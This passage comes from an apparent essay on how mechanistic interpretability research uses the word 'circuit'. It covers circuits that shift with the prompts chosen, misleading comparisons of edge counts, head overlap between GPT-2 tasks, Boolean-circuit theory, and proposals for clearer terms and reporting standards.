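Other research suggests that the mechanisms sometimes do differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues that circuits for single prompts about Mary and John fall into families, which may reflect the sentence templates. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* proposes a separate circuit for each group of prompts that the model processes alike, but acknowledges that someone then has to work out what the prompts in each group have in common.

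Replacing one prompt with a whole dataset reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts or swapping in equivalent examples can change the discovered circuit substantially. A circuit found for a whole task can also fail on particular prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a study in which the indirect object circuit failed systematically on some harmless inputs.

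### From fewer edges to a simpler mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds a circuit with 50 edges for one task and a circuit with 200 edges for another, and concludes that the model uses a simpler mechanism for the first task. This assumes that a mechanism with fewer parts is simpler, which is plausible only if the parts are steps in an algorithm. The researcher has instead counted connections in a chosen graph. The ambiguity is in "part", since "circuit" means a task subgraph throughout.

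A circuit's size depends on the units used to measure it. A circuit with two MLP blocks looks tiny even if it needs thousands of their neurons. Researchers may also choose the size themselves. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* sets the size of each prompt's circuit in advance, at between 1% and 30% of the nodes, so readers can't infer anything about the mechanism from that size.

Even under identical settings, a larger circuit may work the same way as a smaller one, as with the copying circuits for rare and common words. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that researchers commonly treat structural differences between circuits as evidence of distinct mechanisms. Inferring that a smaller circuit has a simpler mechanism would be an example of this, though they don't say that anyone has done so.

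A fair comparison would hold fixed at least the kind of graph, the metric, the ablation and the required accuracy. Gao and colleagues held most of these fixed when they compared sparse models with dense ones, though Drori's results cast doubt on some of the circuits found this way.

### Whether circuits can be counted separately

Each of these arguments treats circuits as distinct objects. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a second task, in which a prompt lists three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. They traced the circuits for both tasks in GPT-2 medium and compared the most important 2% of heads at each stage.

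The two circuits share 25 heads. The name task also uses the negative mover and three heads that turn the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. The colour task also uses three heads that gather information about the question and determine what the mover heads copy. The overlap is therefore 25 of 32 heads, or 78%.

The percentage depends on the denominator. The shared heads make up 86% of the name circuit, 89% of the colour circuit, and 78% of the two circuits combined. When Merullo and colleagues compare the colour task with the greater-than task, they divide by the size of the greater-than circuit alone, and find that 4 of its 18 components (22%) also occur in the colour circuit. As a share of both circuits combined, that overlap would be about 10%. By either measure, the colour circuit overlaps much more with the name circuit than with the greater-than circuit. Merullo and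 colleagues acknowledge that the field has no well-defined criterion for including a component in a circuit, and they don't claim to have solved the problem of measuring overlap.

The subgraph for the colour task leaves out four heads that the name circuit includes, even though they were also active during the colour task. Their signal was too noisy to help. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the account of the name task.

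In larger models, counting shared heads and counting shared roles give different results. The ten most important heads for each task had five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, so GPT-2 XL seems to have two unrelated circuits if we compare only the heads. But several of the heads that matter for names in GPT-2 XL behaved the same way on colours, which suggests something closer to one circuit with redundant heads when we compare roles.

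*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* objects that shared components don't necessarily mean that tasks share an algorithm, since unrelated tasks share components too. When the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different search method. When the nodes were neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks that may do general work every task needs.

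This objection is weaker against Merullo and colleagues, because they mostly compared attention heads for their two main tasks and found little overlap with the greater-than task. Their experiment on attention is better evidence of shared machinery than any overlap figure, because they tested a prediction about what would happen if the heads behaved differently. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) advises researchers not to assume that reuse will either occur or fail in a new setting, which fits both sets of results.

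### Boolean circuits

Papers on transformers also use "circuit" in a sense from complexity theory that is unrelated to interpretability. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and a problem needs a separate circuit for each input length. The class TC0 contains problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. The gates can include majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1.

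Theorists have proved that transformers with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0 if they must answer in a single pass. The result holds for any weights, so it limits what a trained model can compute, but it doesn't imply that the model contains small subgraphs for particular tasks or that anyone could understand them.

### Changing the words

The easiest remedy is to use more specific terms than "circuit". If people wrote "QK matrix", "task circuit" and "attribution graph", the argument that every head is understood would fail, since nobody thinks that every matrix is understandable. More specific terms don't help with the argument about edges, which compares two circuits of the same kind.

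The "full" in Nanda's "full QK-circuit" is a qualifier of this kind. It distinguishes the two QK matrices, but a newcomer might think it means that the circuit completely explains where the head attends.

The reply to *What is a circuit?* recommends using "feature" for a property of the input and "latent" for the model's internal representation of it. Its example is the paper title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, which is about how models represent things rather than which things they represent. A researcher studying circuits can show that one latent affects another without knowing what either represents, but to claim that one feature affects another, they also need evidence of what the latents represent.

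The proposal conflicts with older usage. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that machine learning researchers more widely have long used "feature" to mean a vector representation of data, which is closer to what the reply calls a latent.

### Changing what researchers report

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set conditions on explanations instead of words. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are

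- model-level (about the network itself)
- ontic (about things that really exist in it)
- causal-mechanistic (tracing the process from cause to effect)
- falsifiable

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful only if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also closely match the model's activations.

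Many claims about task subgraphs don't meet this criterion. A list of heads and edges can be behaviourally faithful, but it doesn't predict intermediate values unless it also specifies what each head computes. Matching activations isn't enough either, because a local replacement model uses error corrections to match them by construction. The criterion would need to exclude those corrections.

A more practical remedy is to state the nodes, edges, scope, metric and ablation with every claim. For the best-known task subgraph, this could read: "In GPT-2 small, 26 attention heads recover 87% of the average logit difference on prompts from 15 templates, with every MLP layer left running and the other heads set to their average output on sentences with three different names." A full version would also list the edges and token positions. This is clumsier than "the indirect object circuit", but it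 makes clear that the claim doesn't extend to other models or other sentences, and that 26 is the number of heads.

Bayat Makou and colleagues come close to this practice. They define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, say that this definition intentionally depends on the method, and list the choices that can change the result. However, such a list records the choices made without showing what follows from them.

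Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, address that weakness by separating claims that a component affects behaviour from claims about what it does and claims about how components depend on one another. Evidence for one kind of claim doesn't establish the next. They illustrate the difference between the first two with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden effect came partly from disturbance to other regions, so it did not reveal the region's own role. Ablating an attention head can mislead in a similar way.

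### Whether the field needs a fixed definition

Arguably, context usually makes clear which sense of "circuit" is meant. If a paper reports the eigenvalues of an OV circuit, for example, the word plainly refers to a matrix. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge in their glossary that they use "circuit" more loosely than Olah and colleagues, but this doesn't make their results harder to follow. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that researchers usually resolve disagreements over terms by discussing them in shared venues, without anyone imposing a vocabulary.

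Context helps readers tell which sense of "circuit" a paper means, but it helps less when a claim is repeated elsewhere. *Unboxing the Black Box* defines circuits both by features and by task, and says that studying them could help to prove universality. A reader who knows the field only from that survey can't tell which kind of circuit would have to recur for universality to hold.

The other reply is that early standardisation could establish the wrong concept. Hu and colleagues recount how neuroscientists first explained object recognition by single cells that respond to faces, then by populations of cells, then by how a population's activity changes over time. A standard definition written in the first period would have made the single cell the unit of explanation. Hu and colleagues think research on artificial networks has followed a similar path, and they recommend treating the choice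 of unit as a hypothesis.

This is a good argument against an official definition of "circuit", and recent evidence strengthens it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* raises the possibility of treating a circuit as a "soft" or "fuzzy" subgraph that varies with the input. If that is right, any definition that requires a fixed set of edges would be wrong. It is a weak argument against reporting the nodes, edges, scope, metric and ablation, because researchers could report these for a fuzzy circuit too.
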